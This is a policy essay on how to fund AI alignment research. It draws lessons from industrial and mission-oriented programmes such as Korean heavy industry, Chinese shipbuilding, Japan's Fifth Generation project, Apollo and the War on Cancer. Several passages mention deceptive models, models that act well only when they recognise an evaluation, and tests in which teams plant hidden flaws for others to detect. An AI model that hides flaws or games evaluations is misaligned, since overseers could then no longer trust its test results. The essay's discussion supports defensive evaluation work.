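In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane (2025) used the drive's sudden start and end to measure its effects. He compared how targeted and untargeted manufacturing industries changed after 1972, using data from 1967 to 1986. If the two groups had been on similar paths before the drive, any gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the policy. Output in the targeted industries grew over 100 per cent more than in the others, and output per worker was more than 15 per cent higher. The gap did not come from a decline in the untargeted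 industries, and Lane found no sign that the drive had taken investment from them.

Industries that bought steel, chemicals and other products from the targeted sectors also grew faster, while industries that supplied those sectors gained little. The targeted industries' export performance reached full strength only after the support ended, so an evaluation in the mid-1970s would have missed much of the effect.

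These are among the best results for industrial policy anywhere, but they do not show that the drive was worth its cost. Lane did not measure the cost or examine whether the whole economy would have done better if the credit had gone elsewhere. Other economists have studied parts of that question and disagree. Juhász and colleagues cite one study that linked the drive to a poorer allocation of resources between plants, and another that estimated large long-run gains in welfare. In their review, which Lane co-wrote, they also call the drive "almost certainly exceptionally effective". Bruce Blonigen studied steel policies across many countries and found that those in developing countries hurt exporters that used steel, the opposite of what happened in Korea.

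Korean planners could also copy Japan, which had already built the same industries. They borrowed parts of Japan's economic plan for 1958 to 1968. They had to find out whether Korea could make steel competitively, but they knew that steel could be made and sold. Alignment funders have no such example, because nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people.

### Chinese shipbuilding

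China's government met its target for shipbuilding but got poor value for money. At the start of the century, the country built less than a tenth of the world's ships. The central government named shipbuilding a strategic industry in its plan for 2006 to 2010, and within a few years China had overtaken Japan and South Korea. It met its production goals for 2010 and 2015 several years early.

The Chinese government did not publish its shipbuilding subsidies, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, had to infer them. They estimated what it cost Chinese shipyards to open, invest and build ships before and after the policy began, and treated the unexplained fall in costs as subsidy. They estimated that the subsidies totalled $91bn. They then simulated the world industry with and without each kind of support.

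| Kind of subsidy | Examples | Estimated amount |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap land for new shipyards | $63bn |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit, finance for buyers | $23bn |
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, tax breaks on equipment | $5bn |

China's shipbuilding policy raised investment in the industry by 140 per cent and the country's share of the world market by more than 40 per cent. About 70 per cent of the expansion came at the expense of Japanese and South Korean yards. Each dollar of subsidy added only about 18 cents to Chinese shipbuilders' lifetime profits.

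Most of the waste came from the entry subsidies, which attracted small, inefficient yards that stood idle when orders fell after the financial crisis. Production and investment subsidies did better because they favoured large, efficient yards. Together they raised the industry's revenue by $1.53 for each dollar spent, although this overstates the benefit because revenue doesn't subtract the cost of building the ships. In 2013 the government began to limit support to a "White List" of approved firms. This improved the return, but officials favoured state-owned companies over some of the most efficient yards.

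The 18 per cent figure leaves out some benefits. Barwick and colleagues roughly calculated that the extra ships lowered freight rates by 6 per cent and increased China's trade by $144bn a year, but they did not estimate how much of that added trade was a real gain to the country. The policy may also have helped China build warships. The subsidies are themselves estimated from a model of shipyards' costs, so an error in that model would change every figure.

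Alignment funders may still have reason to pay for new organisations, because a small research group that fails may show others what to avoid, whereas an inefficient shipyard adds only expensive ships. Juhász and colleagues describe something similar in nineteenth-century French cotton spinning. Many of the first mechanised mills had badly laid-out factory floors, and the builders of later mills learned from those mistakes. Anyone who judged the policy by each mill's own results would have called the early ones a waste. Learning from failure is a reason to fund new research groups only if those that fail publish what went wrong, and researchers have little reason to do that unless their funder requires it.

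### Regional grants in Britain

Britain's Regional Selective Assistance scheme paid part of manufacturers' investment costs in struggling areas. European rules determined which areas were eligible and how large the grants could be. When the rules changed, some areas gained or lost support for reasons that had little to do with their recent performance. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, used these changes to compare areas.

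Where the maximum subsidy rose by 10 percentage points, manufacturing employment rose by 10 per cent and unemployment fell. The whole effect came from small firms, while large companies accepted the money without increasing their activity. The small firms hired and invested more, but their productivity did not improve.

A simple comparison of subsidised and unsubsidised plants would have made the scheme look worse than it was, because officials gave grants to plants and areas that were already doing badly. An earlier version of the study, *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, estimated the cost at only $6,300 per job and found no sign that the new jobs came from neighbouring areas or from other plants nearby.

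The difference between small and large firms is a reason for caution about paying frontier labs to do more alignment research, since a small nonprofit is more likely than a large company to be unable to do the work without the money. The comparison isn't exact, because the British grants paid for factories and jobs rather than research.

### When governments picked a technology

Backing an industry is easier than backing a technology that does not work yet. In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined six American attempts to develop technology for commercial use: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, a breeder reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, synthetic fuel from coal, and solar panels. They judged that only the satellite programme met its goals and was worth the cost, but the government ended it. The solar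 programme made good progress before deep budget cuts. They considered the other four almost complete failures.

Cohen and Noll blamed politics more than engineering. Politicians wanted visible results, so agencies built large demonstration plants before researchers had solved the basic problems. Once contractors in many districts depended on a project, legislators defended it even after it no longer made economic sense. Alignment research is less exposed to this pressure because it employs few people and doesn't build large plants in legislators' districts. A foundation that has built an institute around one research direction might still feel a similar pressure to protect it.

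Six programmes are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the verdicts can change over time. Solar panels looked like a modest achievement in 1991. They have since become one of the cheapest sources of electricity, although much of the fall in cost came from later German subsidies and Chinese mass production.

The US Department of Energy's loan programme is the best-known recent example. In 2009 it guaranteed $535m in loans to Solyndra, which made tube-shaped solar panels and went bankrupt two years later. In 2010 it lent $465m to Tesla, then a small maker of electric sports cars, which repaid the loan ahead of schedule in 2013. The same office made both decisions within about a year, so neither outcome is much evidence of how well the office chose.

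The results of the whole loan book are more informative. In late 2014, the department reported losses of about $780m on some $34bn in loans and guarantees, and about $810m in interest received. Supporters described this as a profit, but the comparison leaves out the government's borrowing costs and the risk of further defaults. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2015 that the department expected its loans to cost taxpayers $2.2bn over their lifetime, plus administrative costs. That is a moderate price for a programme that financed some of America's first very large solar farms. But some of those projects might have found private finance anyway, so the results don't establish how much investment the programme added.

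The loan programme also shows that a few successes can outweigh many failures. Juhász and colleagues give another example from Chile, where a semi-public foundation's few successful ventures, above all in salmon farming, reportedly paid for everything else it had backed. They argue that governments don't need to pick winners consistently, as long as they can stop supporting losers. They note that officials kept backing Solyndra long after its prospects had become hopeless.

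An alignment funder can also hope for a few large successes. If one project in twenty produced a reliable way to detect deception, it could justify funding the other nineteen. But that project would bring in no interest or loan repayments, so the funder would need enough money at the start to pay for all twenty.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedents for betting on a particular direction in alignment research are government bets on artificial intelligence. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year attempt to build machines that could reason. According to Thierer and Haaland, American advocates of industrial policy were already warning that Japan was overtaking the United States, and the project seemed to confirm their fears.

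The ministry bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Clara's father, and a rule defining grandmothers, the computer can conclude that Anna is Clara's grandmother. According to *Aim of the Project*, the project's own account, its founders saw logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future computing and chose to build everything on logic programming. Reasoning about difficult problems this way takes an enormous number of steps, so the project also set out to build special computers that would carry out many of them at once.

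A central institute, ICOT, ran the Fifth Generation Computer Project with staff on loan from Japan's computer manufacturers. The project cost ¥54bn (about $417m) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*.

The engineers built most of what they had promised. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, reported that the machines reached 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range, and praised KL1, the project's language for running logic programs on parallel computers. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. Manufacturers lost interest because they saw few programs their customers would want, and because the project relied on Prolog, a logic programming language that most programmers did not use. Feigenbaum had co-written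 a popular book in 1983 urging Americans to respond to the Japanese challenge, so he was not a neutral observer, but he had little reason to play down the project's achievements.

The hardware also dated quickly. Ordinary computers were improving every year because a huge market paid for their development, and specialised machines could not keep ahead of them. Evan Tick, who had worked at ICOT, wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that most foreign researchers praised the project's vision and saw its lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. He thought that outsiders had missed some of its subtler successes. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who led the project, told The New York Times (in a story reproduced by San José State University) that critics who had once called it reckless now attacked it for having "failed to achieve such grand goals".

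Some researchers reject that standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argued that the project was meant to do basic research that would benefit other countries too, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. They thought it had succeeded, partly because some of the research continued after government funding ended in 1995. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, credited the project with spreading knowledge and bringing together researchers, who rarely changed employers in Japan, but doubted that it was a model for future projects.

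The project also changed how other governments funded research. Britain's Alvey programme and the European Community's ESPRIT programme were both partly responses to it. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the change in how governments organised research the project's main effect abroad. According to Treleaven, companies and universities in Europe had previously had little contact, even within a single country.

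These benefits were real, but many of them did not require a bet on logic programming. A project with a broader technical plan would also have trained engineers, published research and put companies in contact with each other. The bet was meant to produce a new kind of computer that people would choose to use, but it did not produce one.

The project met its speed target, which is the most worrying detail for alignment funders. Logical inferences per second were easy to count, but increasing them only mattered if intelligence was mostly fast logical inference. A funder of interpretability could make the same mistake by counting how many features of a model researchers have labelled. That count could rise every year without anyone getting better at telling whether a model is deceiving them.

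### The American response

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. DARPA spent about $1bn on it over ten years, according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whose *Strategic Computing* (2002) is the fullest account.

DARPA's plan was broader than Japan's. It paid for better chips, parallel computers and AI software at the same time, and expected each to support the next. Three military applications would then combine them: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Much of the AI was to come from expert systems, programs that follow rules written by human specialists.

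The pieces were not successfully combined. Chips, computers and software advanced at different speeds, and the people building applications could not wait for the best components, so they often used whatever was available. Expert systems failed in situations that nobody had written a rule for, and writing enough rules was slow and expensive. The Army's vehicle could follow a road in demonstrations, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in light. In the late 1980s DARPA cut back work on the vehicle and shifted its focus towards high-performance computing.

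Roland and Shiman concluded that the initiative failed to produce machine intelligence but left behind valuable technology. Parallel computing became standard in scientific research, and speech recognition and computer vision continued to improve. The initiative also helped fund driverless vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University, where the graduate student Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network in the late 1980s to steer a van by watching a person drive. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following written rules, and nearly all of today's leading AI systems use them. Pomerleau's work was a minor part of the initiative, which focused mostly on other approaches.

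DARPA got more lasting value from its bet than Japan's ministry did, although it also spent more than twice as much. It probably did better partly because it supported many universities and companies with different methods, so other work could carry on when expert systems disappointed. But a broad programme still needs somebody to notice which part is doing well, and DARPA did not follow its driverless van with a large programme on neural networks.

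### Canada's support for neural networks

Neural networks were out of favour for much of the 1990s and early 2000s, and researchers working on them struggled to publish and find money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which had government and private funding, was one of the organisations that did support them. It had helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it agreed to support a new programme led by him. The programme's members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

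By most accounts the programme cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, a tiny fraction of what the Japanese and American projects cost. It paid mainly for researchers to meet, exchange ideas and train students, and let them decide what to try. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students won a well-known image recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies soon began to invest heavily in their method.

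CIFAR deliberately chose an unpopular technical approach, so Canada's support was not neutral. Unlike the Fifth Generation project, however, it risked very little money, built no expensive hardware around the choice, and did not require researchers to reach a set target by a given date.

Canada's support for neural networks suggests that when experts disagree about a method, keeping a few good people working on it can cost less than restarting the field later. It doesn't prove that small grants for unfashionable ideas are the best policy. People remember the programme because neural networks succeeded, and nobody has counted the small programmes for unpopular ideas that led nowhere. The breakthrough also needed powerful graphics chips, developed for video games, and a collection of more than a million labelled images, assembled by researchers in the United States. Without those, Canada's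 money might have kept the field alive for another decade with little to show for it.

Twenty-five years passed between Hinton's move to Toronto and the 2012 contest, and alignment funders may not have that long. If they need a method to work within five years, a handful of researchers with travel money is unlikely to be enough.

### Which conditions for success alignment research shares

Industrial policy has tended to work better under certain conditions, though economists have established these from a limited number of cases. Alignment research only partly meets some of these conditions.

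Export markets gave East Asian governments an outside test of the firms they supported. A Korean steelmaker could lobby officials in Seoul, but it still had to make steel that foreign buyers would pay for. Barwick and colleagues point out that East Asian governments often made support depend on performance, while Latin American governments, whose policies were less effective, had no way to weed out firms that did badly. The nearest equivalent test for alignment research is whether labs choose to use a method they didn't fund. This test is useful, but it favours methods that also improve products.

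Competition also helps. Juhász and colleagues cite a study of Chinese firms in which subsidies and tax holidays raised productivity when they went to more competitive industries. Alignment researchers compete for grants, jobs and recognition, and can criticise one another's published work. But when a research direction has few capable groups, their members often review each other's applications. Competition for a funder's approval, unlike competition for customers, can also reward work that suits the funder's existing beliefs.

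Lane thinks that success probably also depends on a capable public agency, whose officials are competent and have political reasons to do the job well. The sociologist Peter Evans argued that the South Korean government was effective because its officials kept in close contact with companies, and so knew what was going wrong, without letting the companies control them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself, which gives it some of the knowledge that officials usually lack. The departure of the Alignment Project's team showed how easily an agency can lose this capacity. South Korea could keep much of the same policy going for six years, but a small alignment programme may lose most of its expertise when three or four people resign.

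The biggest difference is that output is harder to measure in alignment research. A government can count ships and exports. China's ship count looked good despite a poor return, but economists could later estimate that return from prices and costs. Alignment research has no sales or prices to show that a supported approach is failing. A research group could publish well-regarded papers for ten years, train students and attract other donors while working on a method that would never detect deception in a highly capable model. The decisive test would need a system that does not exist yet, and running that test for the first time on a dangerous system could be disastrous.

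Researchers can build partial substitutes. For example, one team can train a hidden flaw into a model and ask another team to find it without being told what it is. If a method repeatedly fails to find planted flaws, a funder has good reason to doubt it. Success is weaker evidence, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself or one that a more capable model conceals. These tests still resemble a sale more than a publication count does, because the team being tested cannot decide the result. They cost money and bring their designers little credit, so a funder that wants them will usually have to pay separately for people with no stake in the method to run them.

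## Deciding whether alignment can be organised as a mission

The usual model for mission-oriented funding is Apollo, the American programme that put people on the moon in 1969. In 1971, President Richard Nixon tried to repeat its success with the War on Cancer, which missed its goal. Whether alignment could work as a mission depends largely on which of the two it resembles.

### Mazzucato's criteria

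Mazzucato's advice to the European Commission, *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (2018), defines missions as public policies that "draw on frontier knowledge to attain specific goals". A mission is narrower than a social challenge but broader than a single project. Protecting the oceans is a challenge, ridding them of plastic is a mission, and developing a new packaging material could be one project within it.

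Mazzucato gave five criteria for choosing a mission:

- It should be bold and matter to a large part of the public.
- It needs a deadline and a target that people can measure. The target can be a yes-or-no question, such as whether astronauts have landed on the moon and returned, or a number, such as a percentage cut in emissions.
- It should be ambitious enough to prompt research that nobody would otherwise attempt, but achievable in the time allowed, at least in theory.
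- It should involve several disciplines, industries and kinds of organisation.
- More than one technology must be able to achieve it.

She also wanted funders to pay in instalments as researchers reach milestones, and to be able to end a mission whose target is clearly out of reach. However, she thought a mission that missed its target could still count as a partial success if it produced useful spillovers. Alignment funders should be stricter, because almost any large research budget produces something useful, and the spillovers from a failed alignment mission might mainly make AI systems more powerful.

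The criteria are better for ruling goals out than for choosing between those that remain. In a conference talk, *Missions in policy*, Hansen (2025) found Mazzucato's list helpful for excluding missions but insufficient to guide funding decisions.

### The critics' case

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the moon had made so little progress against poverty in its cities. He returned to the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), contrasting medicine, which had learned to prevent or cure many deadly diseases, with education, where teaching methods had hardly improved.

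Mazzucato takes Nelson to mean that technology can't solve social problems by itself, and she thinks a well-designed mission can combine it with politics and economics. Nelson put more weight on missing knowledge. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2023) quotes him as writing that, "given existing knowledge, there were no clear paths to a solution". If he was right, better coordination will achieve little until someone discovers the missing knowledge.

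Whether a mission suits a problem depends on who will use the technology as well as on the science. In *Public R&D and social challenges*, Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) argued that Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, are poor models for problems such as climate change. Each project aimed at a single technological capability and ended once it had achieved it. The government agency that paid for the technology also used it, so nobody had to persuade customers to switch. The European Commission (2024) describes the public agency in the original kind of mission as coordinator, single buyer and main operator. Clean energy, by contrast, has to attract many private users who pay for little of the research, and to compete with products backed by powerful companies.

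Foray and colleagues still thought missions could be valuable if governments designed them for the problem at hand. Henrekson and his co-authors are more hostile. They argue that missions can't solve complicated social problems, that officials lack the information to design them, and that interest groups capture the money. One of their examples is an American campaign to end homelessness, in which federal spending more than doubled while the number of homeless people fell by only 9 per cent. But they chose cases they considered failed or overrated, and they acknowledge that these don't support general conclusions.

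*Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) argues that governments should instead let many entrepreneurs experiment on equal terms. This works best when customers reward successful firms, which is unlikely for much of alignment research.

### American research in the Second World War

The American wartime research effort fits the critics' conditions well. In June 1940, a group of scientists led by the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. It began with eight members and no other staff, and a year later it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). By mid-1946 the office had spent more than $536m through over 2,500 contracts, mostly with universities and companies (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). It paid for major advances in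 radar, helped bring penicillin into mass production, and ran the early atomic research that the Army later took over.

Bush's first condition for any project was that it help win the war. He therefore preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets, which he expected to arrive too late. Military officers helped choose the research problems, and the office sent scientists to the field to help troops use radar. Researchers could find out within months whether a device worked and whether the armed forces wanted it.

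It was hard to predict where the malaria programme's useful result would come from. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people, but their best new drug, chloroquine, came too late for the war. The Army relied instead on atabrine, an existing drug that soldiers had avoided because of its side effects. It did so after the programme's researchers established that atabrine was safe and effective.

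Bush acknowledged that the OSRD had depended on basic science from before the war, and he warned against using wartime methods in peacetime. Gross and Sampat also urge caution, partly because much of the evidence comes from people who ran the programme and had their own policy aims. They still consider the OSRD a better model than the Manhattan Project for an urgent crisis with many separate problems. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) found that OSRD contracts helped create local technology clusters, with benefits for employment and new businesses that lasted until at least the 1970s.

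### The race to the moon

Apollo achieved its goal, but it did less for the economy than its admirers often assume. NASA's annual budget rose from about $7bn in 1961 to $51bn in 1966 (in 2021 prices), and private contractors employed most of the programme's workers. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) asked how much this spending increased manufacturing.

NASA preferred contractors that already had promising technology. To allow for this, the economists used declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme to identify the technologies a space race required. They then searched pre-1958 American patents for counties and industries that already specialised in those technologies, and compared their growth with that of others between 1947 and 1992.

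The space industries in those places grew by 35 to 50 per cent more than others, but other local industries and neighbouring counties did not benefit, and the firms did not become noticeably more productive. Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output. Florida State University's *FSU Researcher Provides New Insight Into Economic Outcomes* gives 60 to 80 cents as typical of government spending. The 30-cent figure is uncertain, because an earlier version of the study, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), put it at $1.60. The research also leaves out benefits outside manufacturing, such as those from NASA's grants to universities.

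The reason for the small spillovers is more useful to alignment funders than the exact figure. In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the study, Kantor described Apollo as an engineering feat that combined existing ideas. Whalley added that people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it. By that standard, weak economic spillovers are no objection to an alignment mission, and a funder worried about capability spillovers might even welcome them. But alignment researchers may not yet have the ideas they would need to combine.

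### The War on Cancer

In 1971 Nixon told Congress that "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" should now go into fighting cancer. According to Henrekson and colleagues, the campaign aimed to find a cure by 1976, the 200th anniversary of American independence. Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, had claimed that a cure was close and that the only things missing were will, money and planning.

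Many researchers disagreed, because they knew little about how cells become cancerous. Sol Spiegelman, who directed a cancer institute at Columbia University, compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Others wanted more work on prevention, but politicians had promised a cure. Critics also argued that researchers who believed viruses caused most cancers had captured a large share of the money.

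No general cure had appeared by 1976, and none has since. In 1992, a group of 68 scientists declared that the campaign had failed to stop the growth in cancer cases and deaths. In 2011, Harold Varmus, then director of the National Cancer Institute, rejected the idea behind the campaign, calling cancer "a complex group of diseases".

The campaign failed as a mission, because no amount of planning could have produced a cure in five years. It was less of a failure as research funding, because it paid for knowledge that eventually helped patients. Varmus had shared a Nobel Prize for work on a cancer-causing virus, which led to the discovery that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer when they mutate. Drug companies later used such findings to design more precise treatments. American cancer death rates began to fall in the early 1990s and have since dropped by about a third, although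 much of that came from people smoking less.

### Putting alignment to the test

Alignment meets several of Mazzucato's criteria. It matters to anyone whom powerful AI systems could affect, and it draws on computer science, mathematics, security and psychology. Political support may be harder to get. In Boston Review's *Back Down to Earth*, a critic of Mazzucato argued that Apollo had excited much of the public, whereas missions such as reducing inequality would face passionate opposition. Alignment research probably has few opponents while it only costs money, but it could quickly gain some if its results implied that labs should slow down.

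Alignment also has many competing approaches, but competition helps only if a funder can compare them. NASA's engineers could compare two designs for a moon landing by calculating their weight, cost and risk. No such calculation can show whether interpretability is ahead of formal verification, or whether the two would solve the same problem.

Alignment is hard to organise as a mission mainly because, unlike a moon landing, it has no agreed test of success. A model that behaves well in every evaluation may be aligned, or it may have learned to recognise evaluations and behave well only during them. People also disagree about whose intentions a system should follow when its user, its developer and the government want different things, and no measurement can settle that.

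A funder would find it just as hard to set the deadline. President Kennedy could choose the end of the 1960s, and missing it would mainly have wasted money and hurt the country's prestige. The useful deadline for alignment depends on when labs build systems that current methods can't control, and a funder can't predict or decide that. With a late deadline, the mission could succeed after the damage was done, while an early one could repeat the mistake of 1976.

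Experts also disagree about whether the goal is realistic. Some expect improved versions of today's training and oversight methods to be enough. Others believe the field still lacks basic concepts, which would put it roughly where cancer research was in 1971. Any target the first group finds ambitious will look impossible to the second, so a committee can't satisfy both by choosing a target in between.

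Adoption is easier in some ways for alignment methods than for clean energy because the customers are a few frontier labs. A government can negotiate with them more easily than with millions of households, and they can afford to pay for research. But the labs compete with one another and can ignore a method that makes their products worse. A government could create some demand by requiring models to pass certain tests before public bodies buy them, though it would be a much smaller customer for models than NASA was for spacecraft.

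### Targets that could work

A government could apply Mazzucato's distinction between a challenge and a mission by treating alignment as the challenge and looking for smaller goals within it to set as missions. One possible mission would be to develop a method that reliably finds planted flaws, since judges would know what it should find.

The target would need to specify both how often the method may miss a flaw and how often it may raise a false alarm. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden flaw, and a method misses 5 per cent of flawed models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. Among 10,000 models, it would catch 95 of the 100 flawed ones but also flag 495 sound ones, so only about 16 per cent of its alarms would be real. If the false alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, about half would be real.

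The test would also have to be large. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of flaws, a method would have to succeed on 59 flawed models without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For a miss rate below 1 per cent, the number rises to 299. Both figures assume that the models are independent tests. If one team planted every flaw in the same way, a method tuned to that team's habits could pass easily, so several teams would have to plant the flaws.

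Other research directions could have similar targets. The figures in this table are only illustrations.

| Target | What would count as success | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Find planted flaws | Missing at most 5% of flawed models and wrongly flagging at most 1% of sound ones | Flaws that arise by themselves, and how to remove a flaw after finding it |
| Help people judge work they can't check alone | Closing 80% of the accuracy gap between unaided people and experts, even when one AI system tries to mislead them | Questions that no expert can answer |
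| Guarantee that a system controlling a power grid stays within safe limits | A proof that checking software accepts | Whether the mathematical model of the grid is accurate, and general-purpose AI |
| Resist deliberate attack | Paid attackers fail to get dangerous help from a model in 5,000 hours | Harm that a model causes without anyone attacking it |

In the second row, if unaided people were right 60 per cent of the time and experts 90 per cent, people using the new method would have to reach 84 per cent. This target could have a large capability spillover, because a better way to judge difficult work is also a better way to train models to do it. The power grid target fails Mazzucato's test of allowing several solutions, since only formal verification could meet it. The government could allow more solutions by accepting other strong evidence of safety, but judges would then have to decide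 how much evidence was enough.

A cap on running costs would make adoption more likely. The funder could also follow Mazzucato's advice on instalments by starting with small models and paying for tests on larger ones only if the error rates stayed low.

Even if researchers met all four targets, they would not have solved alignment. The results might not fit together, as happened with the chips, computers and software in DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. The four targets are still better missions than "solve alignment by 2030", because people could agree afterwards on whether researchers had met them.

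### Proposals for a central project

Some proposals would put much more of the work under government control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) called on the US government to compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment. The government would build secure data centres, cut off from outside networks, where the companies would have to train and test their riskiest models. It would also train models for its own use and give outside researchers access to the insides of large models.

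The proposal's main argument was that companies have no commercial reason to build some dangerous models that researchers need to study. The government could train models to misbehave, or build systems more powerful than companies could yet afford, and observe them under tight security. If alignment proved extremely difficult, the project would at least provide evidence for stopping.

A few billion dollars would no longer put a government years ahead of the labs. The proposal suggested that several billion could give an early view of what was coming, and compared the Manhattan Project's cost of $24bn in today's money with the cost of at most $200m for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. At its spending rate in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would spend about $22bn a year on compute and infrastructure.

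Alignment also differs from the Manhattan Project in a deeper way, because the project's physicists knew what a working bomb would do and a single test in July 1945 showed that they had built one. They were also making a weapon rather than working out how to control it. A central AI project could likewise drift towards building more powerful models, which are easier to demonstrate to politicians than safer ones. Even if its data centre were cut off from the internet, staff could still take what they had learned to their next job.

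Capture is another risk. Under the proposal, leading alignment organisations, including the major AI companies, would have significant input into research priorities, or perhaps run the project. They have much of the necessary expertise, but they would help decide which of their own methods the government should fund. If they were wrong, a central project would leave fewer independent groups to find the mistake.

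The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a much smaller project, which would enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. That body had a budget of about $10m in mid-2025. The enlarged centre would cost $155m to $275m to set up and $67m to $155m a year to run. It would test advanced models, warn the president about urgent threats, and fund or carry out research, including on alignment. Its secure computing cluster might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, because testing a model takes far less compute than training one.

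This would be a permanent institution rather than a mission, since it has no goal that would end it once achieved. But it could provide what a mission needs, including staff who understand the research and a secure place to test a lab's model. The proposal also includes an independent review after three years. A government could then contract outside groups to run several narrow missions at once, much as the OSRD did, without taking control of the labs.

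### Working out which research would be enough

Someone would still have to decide which narrow missions matter. Some alignment researchers argue that almost nobody is paid to do this. They want people to work full-time on predicting how dangerous systems will be built and used, and then on identifying the research that would make those systems safe. Researchers mostly do this in their spare time or in grant applications, where they have a reason to favour their own approach. Staff at foundations and labs do it too, but publish little of their reasoning. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are a partial exception.

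Other researchers doubt that more planning would help. They think people often retreat to strategy when technical work becomes too hard, and that planners without technical experience could send the field in the wrong direction. Trying an idea may reveal more than arguing about it in advance. Planners might also end up choosing between research directions with the same subjective judgement that researchers already use.

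Apollo shows the value of planning and its limits. NASA spent more than a year comparing ways to reach the moon before it decided in 1962 to send a small lander down from a spacecraft in lunar orbit. That decision determined much of what NASA's contractors had to build. But Apollo's planners could rely on well-understood physics, and alignment planners have nothing comparable.

A sensible first step would be to pay a few experienced researchers from rival directions to write down what each approach assumes and which test results would make them abandon it. This would cost very little compared with a mission. If they agreed on some of those tests, the government could consider using them as targets. Otherwise, it would have good reason to delay a large mission and fund research into the disagreement first.

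## Deciding how narrowly to specify a call for proposals

After settling on a goal, a funder writes a call for proposals to tell researchers what it will pay for. The call can leave the subject open, list topics, or describe the finished product in detail. Each choice rests on an assumption about whether the funder or the applicants know more.

| Type of call | Example in alignment | Who needs to know what |
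|---|---|---|
| Open | Any project that reduces the risk from misaligned AI | Applicants know which problems matter and how to work on them |
| Listed topics | Projects on whether models can hide their reasoning | The funder knows which problems matter, and applicants know how to work on them |
| Specified deliverable | Software in a set format that compares a model's written reasoning with its internal computations | The funder knows the problem and what a solution should look like |

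A call can also specify the result strictly and leave the method open. The target of finding planted flaws, for example, would set the required error rates but allow any technique that achieved them.

An open call is harder to review, because reviewers may have to compare a mathematical proof with a set of experiments. Some applicants will also propose things the funder can't use. Narrowing the call makes applications easier to compare, but it can exclude the best idea because nobody at the funder had thought of it.

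### Open and specified grants in the US Air Force

The best direct evidence comes from the US Air Force, which ran open and specified competitions at the same time. It gives research grants to small companies, and for years it asked them for very specific products, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

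In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2024), Howell, Rathje and colleagues compared the two using 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these grants. Three officials scored each application independently, and the Air Force funded the highest scores in each competition until the money ran out. As in the study of NIH medical research grants, the economists compared applicants on either side of the cut-off. They followed the companies until early 2023.

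The table shows how winning a first-stage grant changed a company's chances of each outcome, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Open grant | Specified grant |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the grant programme | +11.4 | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 | No clear effect |
| Patent | +8.9 | Negative, on weak evidence |
| Highly original patent | +7.0 | No clear effect |
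| Further small-business research grants | No effect | Positive, on weak evidence |

The open grants did better even though they were much smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine. The specified grants mainly seem to have helped companies win more of the same grants. That is a poor result for the Air Force, because the military can use a funded technology only by signing a separate contract for it.

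The gap could have arisen because open competitions attracted different companies, which were more likely to have venture capital already and to be based in places like Silicon Valley. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 companies that had applied for specified grants before applying for open ones. Among these, an open grant still raised the chance of a later military contract by about 15 percentage points. They also ranked the specified competitions by how varied the applications were, as a measure of how much freedom companies had. Winners of the broader competitions went on to produce more and better patents, while winning a narrow one seemed to reduce patenting.

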